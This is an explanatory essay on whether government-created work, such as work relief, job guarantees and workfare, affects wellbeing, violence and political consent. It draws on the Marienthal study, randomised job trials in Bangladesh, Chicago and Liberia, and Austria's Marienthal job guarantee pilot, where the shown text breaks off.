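# Created work and social stability: what past works programs and workfare suggest about mass automation

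## What created work is and what it is expected to do

Created work is employment that a government funds more because people need jobs than because it needs what they produce. For example, a city creates work when it hires street sweepers because the local factory has shut, but not when it hires them because the streets are dirty, even though the streets end up equally clean. The best-known example is the Works Progress Administration, which employed jobless Americans in the 1930s as part of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Governments elsewhere still create work. In *The employment guarantee as a tool in the fight against poverty*, Olivier De Schutter (2023), the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, lists Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme, which covered about a tenth of the country's population in 2018, and South Africa's Expanded Public Works Programme,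 which created a million work opportunities in 2021/22.

Economists usually judge a program for the unemployed by whether people find ordinary jobs afterwards. Created work does poorly on that test. A review of 200 studies, most from rich countries, found that public employment programs had no effect on employment rates, while training programs raised them. De Schutter cites the review but replies that a job guarantee is meant to provide employment through the program itself. On that view, the question is what the jobs do while they last, for the people who hold them and for the society that pays for them.

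### Work relief, job guarantees and workfare

Work relief means temporary public jobs that a government gives to needy unemployed people in place of cash aid. The Works Progress Administration was a work relief program.

A job guarantee is a standing public promise to give a paid job to every eligible person who asks for one. The ILO's *The role of public employment programmes and employment guarantee schemes* (2020), a brief from the UN's labor agency, calls a state that makes this promise an "employer of last resort". De Schutter would make the promise an enforceable legal right, so that a government with no job to offer would be breaking the law.

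Workfare is work, or work-like activity, that people must do as a condition of receiving benefits. Lødemel's *Workfare* (2005), which compares programs in six European countries and the United States, identifies three elements: the program is compulsory, is primarily about work, and applies to the lowest tier of public income support. Some economists use the word for any public works program, including voluntary ones, which obscures compulsion, the feature participants may mind most.

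| | Is it voluntary? | What does it pay? | Is the output useful? | Who decides who gets it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work relief | Formally, though the alternative may be no aid at all | A wage, usually low | Varies with the project | Officials, who test need |
| Job guarantee | Yes | Usually the minimum wage | Varies with the project | In principle the applicant, by asking |
| Workfare | No: refusal can cost the benefit | The benefit, sometimes with a supplement | Often a secondary concern | The welfare office |

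Some created work, such as the Gulf monarchies' state jobs for citizens, fits none of the table's rows.

Making a program compulsory can change its purpose. One rationale for workfare is that it acts as an "ordeal", a requirement unpleasant enough that only desperate people will apply for help. A job with that purpose seems unlikely to be very fulfilling, and De Schutter wants participation to be strictly voluntary. Still, Lødemel's review of European evaluations found that most participants in compulsory programs said they were satisfied. Few of the studies looked at what happened to people who dropped out, so this finding may make the programs look better than they were.

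Most public employment schemes pay the statutory minimum wage, and few pay more. A low wage limits the cost and encourages people to leave for ordinary jobs. It also works like a means test, because people with better options stay away. A government with a fixed budget must therefore choose between paying a decent wage and reaching mainly the poor. De Schutter suggests that grading pay by education and experience might make a scheme more popular with the insecure middle class, which is a political argument for spending more per worker.

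Created work sometimes has clear value, though critics often call it make-work, meaning that its output has little or none. Irrigation channels built by an Indonesian program extended the growing season and raised rice output by half. In South Africa's Presidential Employment Stimulus, which began in 2020, about 596,000 of the 795,000 jobs were in basic education, as teaching assistants and other school support. To avoid make-work, De Schutter proposes letting communities and jobseekers choose the projects, as a French scheme for the long-term unemployed does. The French scheme also bars its enterprises from competing with private firms, to prevent publicly created jobs from replacing ordinary ones, which is known as crowding out. But this rule steers the scheme toward work that nobody is already paying for, which is also the work that critics find easiest to dismiss.

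The remaining feature, who decides which people get places, deserves more attention than it gets. Ethiopia's program relies partly on community meetings to identify the neediest households. This uses local knowledge and can make the choices more acceptable, but by one estimate the program misses 81 percent of the people it is meant to reach. When Rwanda let communities choose, the figure was 97 percent. De Schutter warns of nepotism and of local elites capturing the places. Anyone with discretion over the list of names can also practice clientelism by giving or withholding public benefits in exchange for political support.

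### Meaning, legitimacy and consent

Three questions apply to every program, and they need separate answers.

One question is whether created work gives people meaning. A job provides income, its manifest benefit, and may also provide what psychologists call latent benefits, such as daily structure, company and status. Created work should be judged against ordinary jobs, which vary in how much meaning they provide. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind 2023) cites a survey of seventeen advanced economies in which only a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gives their life meaning. In Britain, almost 40 percent of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. It would therefore not be unusual if created work left some participants bored.

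Another question is whether the program has legitimacy, meaning that participants and the public who pay for it believe it is fair and deserves to exist. This depends partly on what the program produces and what it costs, but also on who gets in.

The last is political consent, the willing acceptance of a government or political order. Consent differs from social stability, which means low levels of crime, riot, insurgency and political breakdown. A country can be stable because people accept how it is run, or because they are afraid to object.

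An invented case shows that created work can please its workers and keep a town quiet without taxpayers seeing it as legitimate. A mill closes, and the town council hires two hundred of the former hands to restore a canal. They like working outdoors with old colleagues, and neighbors stop to watch the locks reopen. Then taxpayers learn that the council leader drew up the hiring list and that half the people on it are relatives and party members. They still have the canal they admired, but they now resent the crew, and the program has lost its legitimacy even though the work is the same. At the next election the whole crew votes for the council leader, because they know the leader can take them off the list. The town is quiet and the incumbent has won, but neither fact is evidence of consent. A neighboring town might get the opposite result by drawing lots for jobs filling potholes, which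 taxpayers would think fair and cheap but workers would find tedious.

### How created work might steady a society

De Schutter writes that jobs for young people can help avoid resentment and potential radicalization. He cites no study of a program to support this, and he acknowledges elsewhere that many other factors cause political violence. The claim is plausible, but it combines several mechanisms with different policy implications.

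The simplest way created work could promote stability is by giving people an income. Someone who can pay the rent has less reason to steal or to take a wage from an armed group. If income is the only reason created work helps, giving people the same sum without requiring work should do as much good, probably at lower cost. Studies that compare created work with cash of equal value would test this.

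A job also fills time. People who are at a worksite all day are not on the street, and they go home tired. If this is how created work reduces trouble, then trouble should fall during working hours and return when the contracts end. The value of the output should make no difference, so digging holes and refilling them should reduce trouble as much as building a school.

If created work helps people mainly by giving them standing in the eyes of others, useful work should help more than useless work at the same pay and hours. Long-term unemployed people suffer from the belief that they contribute nothing, and a job can counter that belief if other people respect the job. On this view, workfare should help less than voluntary work, because it marks its participants as people the state had to compel.

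Insurance is harder to observe because a standing guarantee can matter to people who are not using it. A farmer who knows that there will be paid work if the rains fail has an alternative to crime or rebellion. The effect should show up in bad years and nearly disappear in good ones. Evidence from Ethiopia supports part of this. When the pandemic struck in 2020, the share of households reporting food insecurity rose by 11.7 percentage points, but by only 2.4 points among households in the safety net program. These figures don't show whether the better-protected households were also less likely to turn to crime or unrest.

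Finally, created work can make people dependent on whoever hands out the jobs. This dependence may produce order and votes without improving wellbeing, and a government that wants obedience may prefer this mechanism to the others. If this happens, support for the incumbent should be stronger where a mayor chooses who gets the jobs than where a fixed rule decides. That support should fade once the mayor loses control of the jobs, and people should express more loyalty in public than in an anonymous survey.

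More than one of these effects can operate at once, and they can conflict. A wage low enough to keep out everyone but the poor buys less and may carry less respect. A program can also create grievances. De Schutter notes that choosing some areas over others may sharpen resentment between communities that benefit and those left out.

### What trials and natural experiments can show

Comparing participants with non-participants is an unreliable way to measure a program's effect, because the two groups differ from the start. In several of the programs Lødemel reviewed, welfare officers selected the people most likely to find regular work. Many of those people might have found work without help, and the program would still have looked like a success.

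A randomised trial removes this problem. Researchers take a group of people who could all do the job and use a lottery to choose who is offered it. With enough people, the winners and losers are alike on average in health, motivation and everything else, so the offer very likely caused any later difference between them. A trial with several groups can also separate possible causes, such as the work and the pay, by giving some people work, others the same money without work, and others nothing. In a review of research up to 2000, Lødemel found many large trials of workfare in the United States but few solid evaluations of any kind in Europe.

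Trials have important limits for studying order and votes. A few hundred jobs in one district will not change national wages or the ruling party's standing. When a trial assigns jobs by lottery, officials can't choose who gets them, which largely removes the dependence mechanism. Such a trial may show that created work makes people happier without showing how a party machine would use the same jobs.

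In a natural experiment, researchers look for a case in which some rule or accident outside their control gave a program to certain people or places and not to others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A government might launch a scheme in half its districts one year and in the rest two years later. If crime falls in the early districts just after their launch, and in the late ones just after theirs, the program is a good candidate for the cause. Researchers can use this method to study elections, riots and insurgencies, which no one could ethically or practically randomise. Its main weakness is the assumption that the districts would have followed similar paths without the program. Governments seldom choose their first districts at random, and tend to begin where poverty is worst or where they need votes. For a revolution or a collapse of government, there may be no comparison group,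 and researchers then have to rely on ordinary history, which leaves much room for dispute about causes.

### Why the question has returned

Fear of AI has revived interest in created work. In a Pew survey of US adults that ended on October 4, 2026, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, and 48 percent were very concerned that people who want work cannot find it, the highest share since Pew began asking five years earlier (Brown and Rothschild 2026, *Concern about finding a job is spiking*). Gallup found that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Members of Congress have responded with proposals that include a tax on AI companies to fund new jobs (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

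Job losses from automation have not arrived on anything like the scale people fear. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the unemployment rate fell only because the labor force shrank. Analysts disagreed about how to interpret the figures, and one described the economy as at or very near full employment. Meanwhile, investment in AI was helping to add factory jobs. In October, new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, a run seldom seen since the 1960s, though hiring was weak and unemployed people were having trouble finding work.

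Nobody has yet observed created work under mass automation, when AI and machines do most of the work that people are now paid for. The evidence is by analogy, from places where some people lost their jobs while others kept theirs and paid taxes. Susskind doubts that even a well-established link between work and wellbeing would hold in a world where most adults have no job. Unemployment may be harmful partly because the neighbors still have jobs, and the standing that a created job confers may depend on the same contrast.

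## What losing work does to people: Marienthal in 1931 and later studies

The best-known study of unemployment is *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in 1933. Marienthal, a village of 1,486 people southeast of Vienna, had grown up around a textile mill that closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. The study reports that two years after the closure, 367 of the village's 478 families had nobody in work.

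Nearly all of these families lived on unemployment relief. Their incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages, and the payments shrank the longer a person went without a job. People could also lose their relief for earning small amounts. One man lost his for making a little money with a mouth organ, and a woman lost hers for delivering milk and keeping some for her children. Unlike workfare, this system required people to stay idle to keep their benefits. This also makes it hard to separate the effects of idleness in Marienthal from those of poverty.

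### How the researchers worked

About ten psychologists from Vienna spent some 120 working days in the village between late 1931 and May 1932, and one of them, Lotte Danziger, lived there for around six weeks. They gave out second-hand clothes, ran a free clinic and taught a course in dress patterns so that they would not be there simply as reporters, and took notes as they worked. They compiled a file on every family, recorded 62 life histories and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day. They also counted library loans and timed pedestrians from a concealed window.

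The team's methods were inventive but not always scrupulous. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reports that the team agreed to continue the popular sewing class only if the women handed over their household accounts. In a foreword to the 1971 translation of *Marienthal*, Lazarsfeld admitted that the team had never explained how it chose its samples and had sorted families into types by intuition.

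| Type of household | How the family lived | Estimated share of the village | Average monthly income per adult man or equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbroken | Kept the home in order, made plans and still looked for work | 23% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | Kept the home in order and felt fairly content, but had no plans or hopes | 70% | 30 schillings |
| In despair | Kept the home in order, but felt hopeless and had stopped looking for work | 2% | 25 schillings |
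| Apathetic | Neglected the home and children and had stopped planning even a few days ahead | 5% | 19 schillings |

The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look, because the researchers estimated them from their general knowledge of the village. They had detailed notes on only a hundred families, chosen for visits because they needed help most, and 36 of those families were in despair or apathetic. The people still in the village may also have been more passive than the original workforce. Sixty people had already emigrated, 47 of them under forty, and the researchers thought these were probably the most energetic.

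Their evidence on time is more direct. A 33-year-old man recorded on his time sheet that he woke his sons for school, fetched wood and water, and went out to the field to avoid discussing lunch with his wife. His next entry was "In the meantime midday comes around." Many men had trouble accounting for whole hours, and 88 of 100 men wore no watch. Yet the same households could account for their spending almost to the penny, so the gaps in the time sheets don't seem to come from carelessness or inability.

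Women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had homes to run, so their days kept a routine. They had less work overall, because many of them used to do the housework at night after an eight-hour shift. Even so, they told the researchers they wanted to go back, and not only for the money. One said that returning to the factory would be "the happiest day of my life".

### Resignation and revolt

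Marienthal had been a very political village, but its people became less politically active when they lost their work and had far more time. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, even though unemployed readers paid only four groschen a copy. A lighter paper with the same politics cost them ten groschen, but its subscriptions fell by only 27 percent. Library loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and acquired more books.

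The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members between 1927 and 1931, and the German nationalist athletic club lost half. Fees for the unemployed were nominal, so cost was probably not the main reason. Groups that offered some financial advantage did better. The cycling club, which helped with insurance, kept its members, and a cremation society grew by 19 percent. Oeser, a psychologist, overstated the decline in a 1939 summary of the study by writing that political clubs disappeared.

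Voting hardly changed. The Social Democrats won 80 percent of the vote in 1929 and 79 percent in 1932. Turnout stayed above 90 percent, but voting was compulsory. Hostility between the parties eased, but neighbors may have become more hostile to each other. In 1928–29 villagers sent the authorities nine denunciations, typically accusing someone of working while on relief. In 1930–31 they sent 28, of which 21 proved unfounded.

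All this counts against the fear that joblessness leads to revolt. The people of Marienthal were hungry, had good reason to be angry and had plenty of time to organize, but they withdrew instead. Some still held radical views. An unemployed man of 25 wrote in an essay for the researchers that capitalism would soon collapse and that he would love to help establish socialism. But the men at the Workmen's Club, most of them about his age, mainly played cards and chess.

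People stayed calm because they had stopped expecting anything to change. Few had come to approve of the government or of their situation. A government that cared only about order might conclude that it could safely leave the unemployed alone.

Marienthal was one village studied over one winter, so it would be rash to conclude from it that unemployed people stay calm. Jahoda and colleagues pointed out that the opposite was happening in Germany in 1932, and wondered whether Marienthal stayed calm because everyone there shared the same fate. They thought worsening conditions might yet lead to revolt or migration, but said they couldn't predict either. Resigned people may also be open to recruitment by anyone who offers them something to do. Lazarsfeld suggested in 1971 that the Nazi movement owed part of its early success to taking unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary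 training, though he gave no data. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) shows that the study lent support at the time to arguments that unemployed workers were as likely to become reactionaries as revolutionaries. Created work might therefore calm people, but it might also restore the energy and contacts needed for protest.

 Created work might therefore calm people, but it might also restore the energy and contacts that they need to protest.

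Jahoda came to favor created work, even from a government she detested. In his introduction to a later edition of *Marienthal*, the sociologist Christian Fleck recounts that she returned to the village in late 1933, when Austria's new authoritarian regime was pressing unemployed people into a nominally voluntary work service. She opposed the regime, which later imprisoned her, but she argued for the scheme because she thought only work of some kind could counter the resignation. A few years later she studied a self-help project for unemployed miners in Wales and reported that the miners distinguished real work from surrogate work. The project's leader told her this interpretation would destroy his life's work, and she withheld the manuscript, which appeared some fifty years later.

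### Is it the money or the job?

Jahoda later turned these observations into the theory of manifest and latent benefits. She listed five latent benefits of work, which people get whether or not they look for them: time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. She thought unemployment causes distress mainly because people lose these benefits. The psychologist David Fryer argued instead that the main harm comes from losing the income, because people short of money lose control over their lives and can't plan for the future. If he is right, cash alone should prevent most of the harm.

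The Marienthal findings offer some support for both explanations. Income was highest among the unbroken families and fell steadily across the groups to the apathetic ones, as Fryer would expect. But women kept their sense of time while living in the same poor households as men, which suggests that having things to do mattered separately from income.

Creed and Macintyre tested the two theories on unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing, according to the research review in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026). Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, while social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show what caused what. For example, someone who is already depressed may find it harder to structure a day. Still, the result makes it hard to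 defend either theory alone.

European surveys make the weak result for social contact less surprising. They find that unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, but do take less part in clubs and costly outings. Lack of money seems to explain much of that. Marienthal is a partial exception, since people there left clubs that cost them almost nothing.

### How large the harm is

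Researchers have since studied unemployment on a much larger scale than the Marienthal team did. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, pooled more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people, compared with 16 percent of people with jobs. Part of the gap arises because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that follow the same people over time also find that mental health worsens after job loss.

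Plant closures are a better test of whether losing work harms health, because a closing factory dismisses healthy and unhealthy workers alike. In a Danish study that Chan and colleagues describe, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79 percent higher risk of death in the year of the closure. Twenty years later their risk was still 11 percent higher. Deaths from suicide, alcohol-related disease, mental illness and traffic accidents all rose. These are increases in a risk that is usually small for people of working age, but they occurred in a country with a generous welfare state.

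Money does seem to reduce the harm of losing work. In another study of plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Savings protected the Americans but made no detectable difference to the Europeans. Attitudes to work also differ between the two places, so the safety net may not explain the whole gap. But comparisons between American states also found that more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk.

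Some research finds that employed and unemployed people feel about equally good over an average day, even though the unemployed are much less satisfied with their lives. Many people don't enjoy working, and those without jobs can spend more of the day on things they like. A created-work program could therefore raise participants' satisfaction with their lives without making their days more pleasant, and evaluators who measured only mood might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

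### Norms and choice

Much of the harm seems to depend on what other people expect of the unemployed. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement age and became pensioners. Their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. A wider European study found a 23 percent fall in depression when people passed their country's early retirement age.

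A change in status can explain this improvement, because society expects an unemployed person of 55 to work but doesn't expect it of a pensioner. Retirement didn't restore lost income or time structure, so those can't explain it. Retirement may also bring relief from job applications and from the officials who check them, so the shame of being unemployed is probably not the whole explanation.

If unemployment hurts mainly through lost status, it should hurt less where it is common. In a British study, unemployed people's wellbeing suffered less when their partner, or others of the same sex in their region, were also out of work. But in the Danish research, job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. Having jobless neighbors may ease the shame of unemployment without reducing the risk to health, which fits the mixture of composure and decline in Marienthal.

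Choice also matters. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel they had to retire, often because of illness, a layoff or the need to care for someone. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired willingly, even when researchers adjust for health and income. Unhappy retirees may be more likely to say they had no choice, so the true effect could be smaller. Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

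Most people who have the choice keep working. In studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85 to 89 percent stayed in work, although average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 in Sweden to $7.2 million in one American study. Many of the Swedes took unpaid leave or cut their hours. Winners were more likely to stay if they found their jobs rewarding. They were keeping jobs they already had, so their behavior is weak evidence that they would accept whatever jobs a government assigned them.

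### How much work is enough

A created job may not need to be full-time to benefit the person who holds it. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) used survey data collected between 2009 and 2018 from more than 70,000 British adults of working age, and compared each person's answers across years. Mental health improved when people without work took jobs of one to eight hours a week. For most groups, longer hours brought little further benefit.

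Comparing the same people over time removes the effect of lasting differences in personality or background, but some people may have taken a job because they were already feeling better. These were also ordinary jobs that employers wanted done. Even so, research on volunteering by older adults found similar benefits from about an hour a week, with little extra gain beyond two hours.

The result suggests that five people could share one full-time created job and each get most of the psychological benefit, but each would get only a fifth of the wage. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing in the Australian study, so such a program would probably also need to pay them a separate income. The Austrian employment service chose a more conventional design for the job guarantee it began in Marienthal in 2020. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates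 that program.

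## Randomised offers of work: a refugee camp in Bangladesh and trials with people at risk of violence

The best evidence on whether a job benefits people beyond its wage comes from refugee camps in southern Bangladesh. About 780,000 Rohingya, a largely Muslim people from Myanmar, fled there in late 2017 to escape ethnic cleansing. They can't legally take jobs in Bangladesh, and military checkpoints around the camps make it risky to look for informal work outside. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 camp residents aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks, and randomly chose which of them got a job.

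### A job or the same money

The trial lasted eight weeks and had three groups. A control group of 165 people received 50 taka a week, about 60 US cents, for answering a short survey. A cash group of another 165 people answered the same survey and received 450 taka a week, which the researchers estimated was enough to at least double a person's weekly consumption. The remaining 415 people were offered a job, and all of them accepted. It paid 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, so they earned about as much as the cash group received.

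The workers walked around their part of the camp four times each working day and recorded what fifteen of their neighbors were doing, such as napping, praying or queuing for rations. They made tally marks under pictures, so they didn't need to be able to read. The job took about seven and a half hours a week, within the one to eight hours that was enough to improve mental health in the British survey data.

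The researchers measured wellbeing in seven ways. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. An improvement of 0.24 would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about nine places.

| Measure | What the researchers asked about | Effect of the job | Effect of cash | Clear difference between job and cash? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
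| Depression | Nine symptoms in a standard screening test | 0.24 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Stress | Nervousness, frustration and trouble falling asleep | 0.24 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.29 | 0.23 | No |
| Sociability | Number of conversations with adults the day before | 0.17 | 0.08 | No |
| Self-worth | Their own value to their family and community | 0.14 | −0.09 | Yes |
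| Sense of control | How far chance seemed to rule their lives | 0.23 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Stability | How secure they felt now and expected to feel in five years | 0.25 | 0.07 | Yes |

On an index of all seven measures, the job improved wellbeing by 0.21 and the cash by 0.06, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. For comparison, a year of weekly counseling sessions for Rohingya mothers in the same camps reduced depression by 0.15. Most workers still screened positive for some degree of depression, though the job lowered the share by ten percentage points from 84 percent in the control group.

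Unlike the other outcomes, life satisfaction rose almost as much with the cash as with the job. An evaluator who measured only life satisfaction would have concluded that the work added nothing beyond the cash.

Workers may have exaggerated how well they felt to please the people paying them. But they also did better than the cash group on memory and arithmetic tests, which are harder to fake, although workers keen to impress an employer might have tried harder on those too. The most persuasive evidence against exaggeration is what the workers did when the eight weeks ended.

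The researchers offered the workers one more week of work, explaining that there was too little money left to pay everyone the old wage. Each worker named the lowest wage they would accept. The researchers then drew a wage at random, and anyone who had asked for that much or less could work for the wage drawn. Under this rule, nobody gains by asking for more than the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 percent of the workers were willing to work for nothing. The researchers offered these people 200 taka to answer a brief survey instead, about as much as the average participant had in savings when the trial began. Even then, 55 percent of all the workers preferred the unpaid job. Hussam and colleagues' abstract puts the share willing to forgo cash at 66 percent, but the detailed results in the working paper support 55 percent.

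One unpaid week after eight paid ones doesn't show that people would work for free indefinitely. People in places with little else to do may also accept low pay, which an unscrupulous employer could exploit. Hussam and colleagues suggest that a legal minimum wage may be especially important there.

### What the job provided

The trial supports only part of Jahoda's list of latent benefits. Status within the family seems to have mattered. When the researchers asked participants to rank themselves against the most valued person in their family, workers ranked themselves higher than cash recipients did.

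There is less evidence that work helped by structuring people's time. The researchers gave some workers, chosen at random, a calendar of all their working days, and told the others their schedule a week at a time. The calendar made no difference to how secure workers felt, though even an unpredictable job gives a day some structure. Workers also reported about as many idle hours as cash recipients, and those who had been most idle before the trial gained no more from working than the rest. Few participants kept track of time by the clock, so the reported hours are rough.

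Doing the work seems to have helped more than simply being employed. Workers' reported wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each extra day since they had last worked.

Men gained more from having a job than from receiving the same amount of money without working. The job reduced men's depression by 0.28 standard deviations, while cash did not reduce it. The job also raised men's sense of their value to their families, which cash may have lowered. Women improved modestly with either, and there was no clear difference between the two. One explanation is that Rohingya men expect to be breadwinners and may feel that a handout confirms their failure.

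It is uncertain whether the job benefited men more than women. In the abstract of a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues described the effects as concentrated among men, but by 2022 they called the evidence for this suggestive. Women made up less than a third of the sample, and the researchers could recruit only those whose husbands gave permission. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between men's and women's gains from the job.

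### Was it make-work?

The researchers invented the job to study how having a job affects people, so it was a very pure form of created work. But the participants had reason to think it was useful. The recruiters told them that knowing how refugees felt and spent their days would help the team provide what the community needed. At least 98 percent of the workers completed their sheets in every week of the trial, but this is weak evidence that they believed the work was useful, because they could lose pay for doing it badly. The published list of survey questions includes none about whether the workers thought the tallies were worth collecting.

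The job may have helped workers for reasons other than its stated purpose. They felt only slightly more valuable to their community, and that gain almost vanished when the researchers accounted for how valuable they felt to their families. A man's family may care that he has a job and brings home money he has earned, even if nobody uses the tally sheets. The trial can't show whether people benefit from work they know to be pointless. Testing that would require a fourth group to do the same task for the same pay after being told that nobody would use the results.

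The lack of other jobs in the camps made the experiment clean, because few people in the control group could find work of their own. But it probably also made the job unusually attractive. Participants were spending about eight waking hours a day on things like napping or sitting idle. The job was light and part-time and carried no risk of dismissal, which is seldom true of digging ditches or mending roads.

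Scarcity may also have added to the job's prestige. Only five people took part in each block of about 200 adults, so a man who got a job had something that most of his neighbors lacked. If every adult in the block had been given the job, it might have done less for his standing at home. The camp resembles a society without work in some ways, but its residents had not grown up in one. Most participants had worked in Myanmar before they fled, and they brought with them the belief that an adult should have a job.

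### Chicago: fewer arrests, mostly after the jobs ended

Work that makes people feel better does not necessarily make them less violent. In *Summer jobs reduce violence among disadvantaged youth*, Heller (2014) matched applicants for a Chicago jobs program to police records to test whether the work reduced violence. The 1,634 applicants came from 13 schools in violent neighborhoods. They were a little over 16 on average, and about a fifth had been arrested before.

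A lottery offered 730 of them an eight-week job in the summer of 2012, at the Illinois minimum wage of $8.25 an hour. Half of the offers were for 25 hours of work a week, and the rest were for 15 hours of work and 10 hours of paid classes on managing their thoughts and emotions. About three quarters accepted. They worked for nonprofits and government offices, in jobs such as camp counselor or gardener, with an adult mentor for about every ten of them.

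Over the next 16 months, there were 9.1 arrests for violent crime per 100 young people in the control group and 5.1 per 100 among those offered a job, a reduction of 43 percent. Arrests for property crime, drug crime and other offenses did not change significantly.

The timing suggests that the jobs did more than fill the teenagers' time. There were about 0.5 fewer violent-crime arrests per 100 people while the program was running, which could easily be chance, and 3.5 fewer in the 13 months after it ended. Being busy may have prevented some violence in the summer, when there were few arrests in either group, but it can't explain the later drop. Most of the jobs were also during business hours, while most crime happens in the evenings and at weekends.

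Pay is a more plausible explanation. Participants earned about $1,400 on average, a large sum in neighborhoods where a third of households were below the poverty line, and some of the money may have lasted beyond the summer. But if money were the main cause, theft should have fallen at least as much as violence. Heller thinks the pattern fits better with improved self-control and handling of conflict, which matter more for violence than for other crimes. The classes on those skills made no additional difference, but the teenagers may have learned them from their mentors or the work. School attendance did not improve, so extra time in class is an unlikely cause.

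The result is hard to apply to created work in general because few public works crews have a mentor to help each member get along with the boss. Heller also chose people who were still in school because earlier programs for young people who had dropped out had a poor record. Several major programs had no effect on delinquency, and the two that reduced it in experiments cost more than their benefits were worth. Unemployed adults may respond more like the dropouts than like Heller's students.

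The effect itself is also in some doubt. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programs, classes this one as ineffective and reports no statistically significant difference in arrests for violence or anything else. Heller's estimate amounts to about 29 fewer arrests among the 730 people offered jobs, so a few teenagers behaving differently could change it considerably. The trial is much better evidence that jobs don't work only by keeping people busy than that they reduce violence by 43 percent.

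### Liberia: something to wait for

Unemployed former soldiers are more likely to rebel than teenagers looking for summer jobs. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) reports a field experiment with high-risk men in Liberia, many of whom had fought in its civil wars. The program trained the men to farm and gave them starting capital inputs so that they could earn a living for themselves, rather than creating jobs in the usual sense.

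Fourteen months after the program ended, men who had accepted the offer were doing more farm work and making more profit from it. They spent less of their working time on illicit activities, though they did not give them up altogether. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. Training seems to have done little for men who received no capital.

The men who never got their inputs, and were expecting a cash payment later instead, reduced their illicit and mercenary activities the most. The reduction could not have come from money they had already spent or farms they had already stocked. A man who expects a payment has a reason to stay out of prison and be at home when it arrives. Blattman and Annan conclude that men weigh illegal work against what peaceful work pays, and that future and continuing rewards matter most.

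This finding favors a standing job guarantee over a single period of relief work, because people with a guarantee always have something to lose. But men who stay out of trouble because they expect a payment may return to it once they have been paid. A government could also use the same incentive to keep them away from a protest.

### How long the gains last

A temporary job is more worthwhile if its benefits last after the wages stop. The Bangladesh researchers interviewed their participants again six weeks after the trial ended, using a shorter set of questions. Former workers still scored 0.16 standard deviations above the control group, compared with 0.04 for former cash recipients. They were no more likely than the cash group to have found other work, so new jobs don't explain the difference. Six weeks is too short to show whether the benefit would last through a year without work.

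In Chicago, the gap in violent-crime arrests between the two groups kept widening for about eight months after the jobs ended, and then stopped. After that, the program probably no longer changed behavior, although the violence it had already prevented is still a benefit.

A program in Côte d'Ivoire was much closer to ordinary public works. Bertrand, Crépon and colleagues (2021) evaluated it with the country's government in *Do Workfare Programs Live Up to Their Promises?* Participation was voluntary, despite the word "workfare" in the title. The program chose participants at random from young urban applicants and employed them for seven months at the formal minimum wage. Some also received training in running a small business or looking for work.

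The program improved participants' wellbeing and increased their savings, according to Chicago Booth's *How Norway Reduced the Rich-Poor Earnings Gap*, a business school article that also covers the Ivorian trial. Workers can keep their savings after a temporary job ends, but people can also save a cash grant. The trial was not designed to separate the effect of working from that of being paid. The article notes that simple cash transfers might achieve some of the same gains, and that the benefits of the work would have to be large, probably unrealistically so, to justify its cost. It also suggests that the program might reduce crime by taking up participants' time, but the timing of the arrests in Chicago gives little reason to count on that.

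The economic case for created work over cash therefore depends heavily on the psychological benefits of working, and only the Bangladesh trial, of these four, measured those benefits separately from the money. It found that they were fairly large for eight weeks, at least for men who badly wanted a job. The evidence on social order points to other causes, which don't require participants to find the work meaningful. In Liberia, the prospect of future income did most to keep men away from violence, and in Chicago the teenagers seem to have changed in some way that outlasted the job.

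None of the trials measured political consent. The Rohingya worked for a charity, in a country that didn't allow them to take ordinary jobs. Heller counted arrests. A Liberian who turns down work as a mercenary may not think any better of his government.

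## Austria's voluntary job guarantee in Marienthal, 2020–2024

From October 2020 to March 2024, residents of Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, could take a guaranteed job after nine months out of work. The regional public employment service ran the pilot program, called MAGMA, on a budget of €7.4 million. Its main purpose was to end long-term unemployment in the town by providing jobs directly, so staying in the program did not count as a failure.

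### How the guarantee worked

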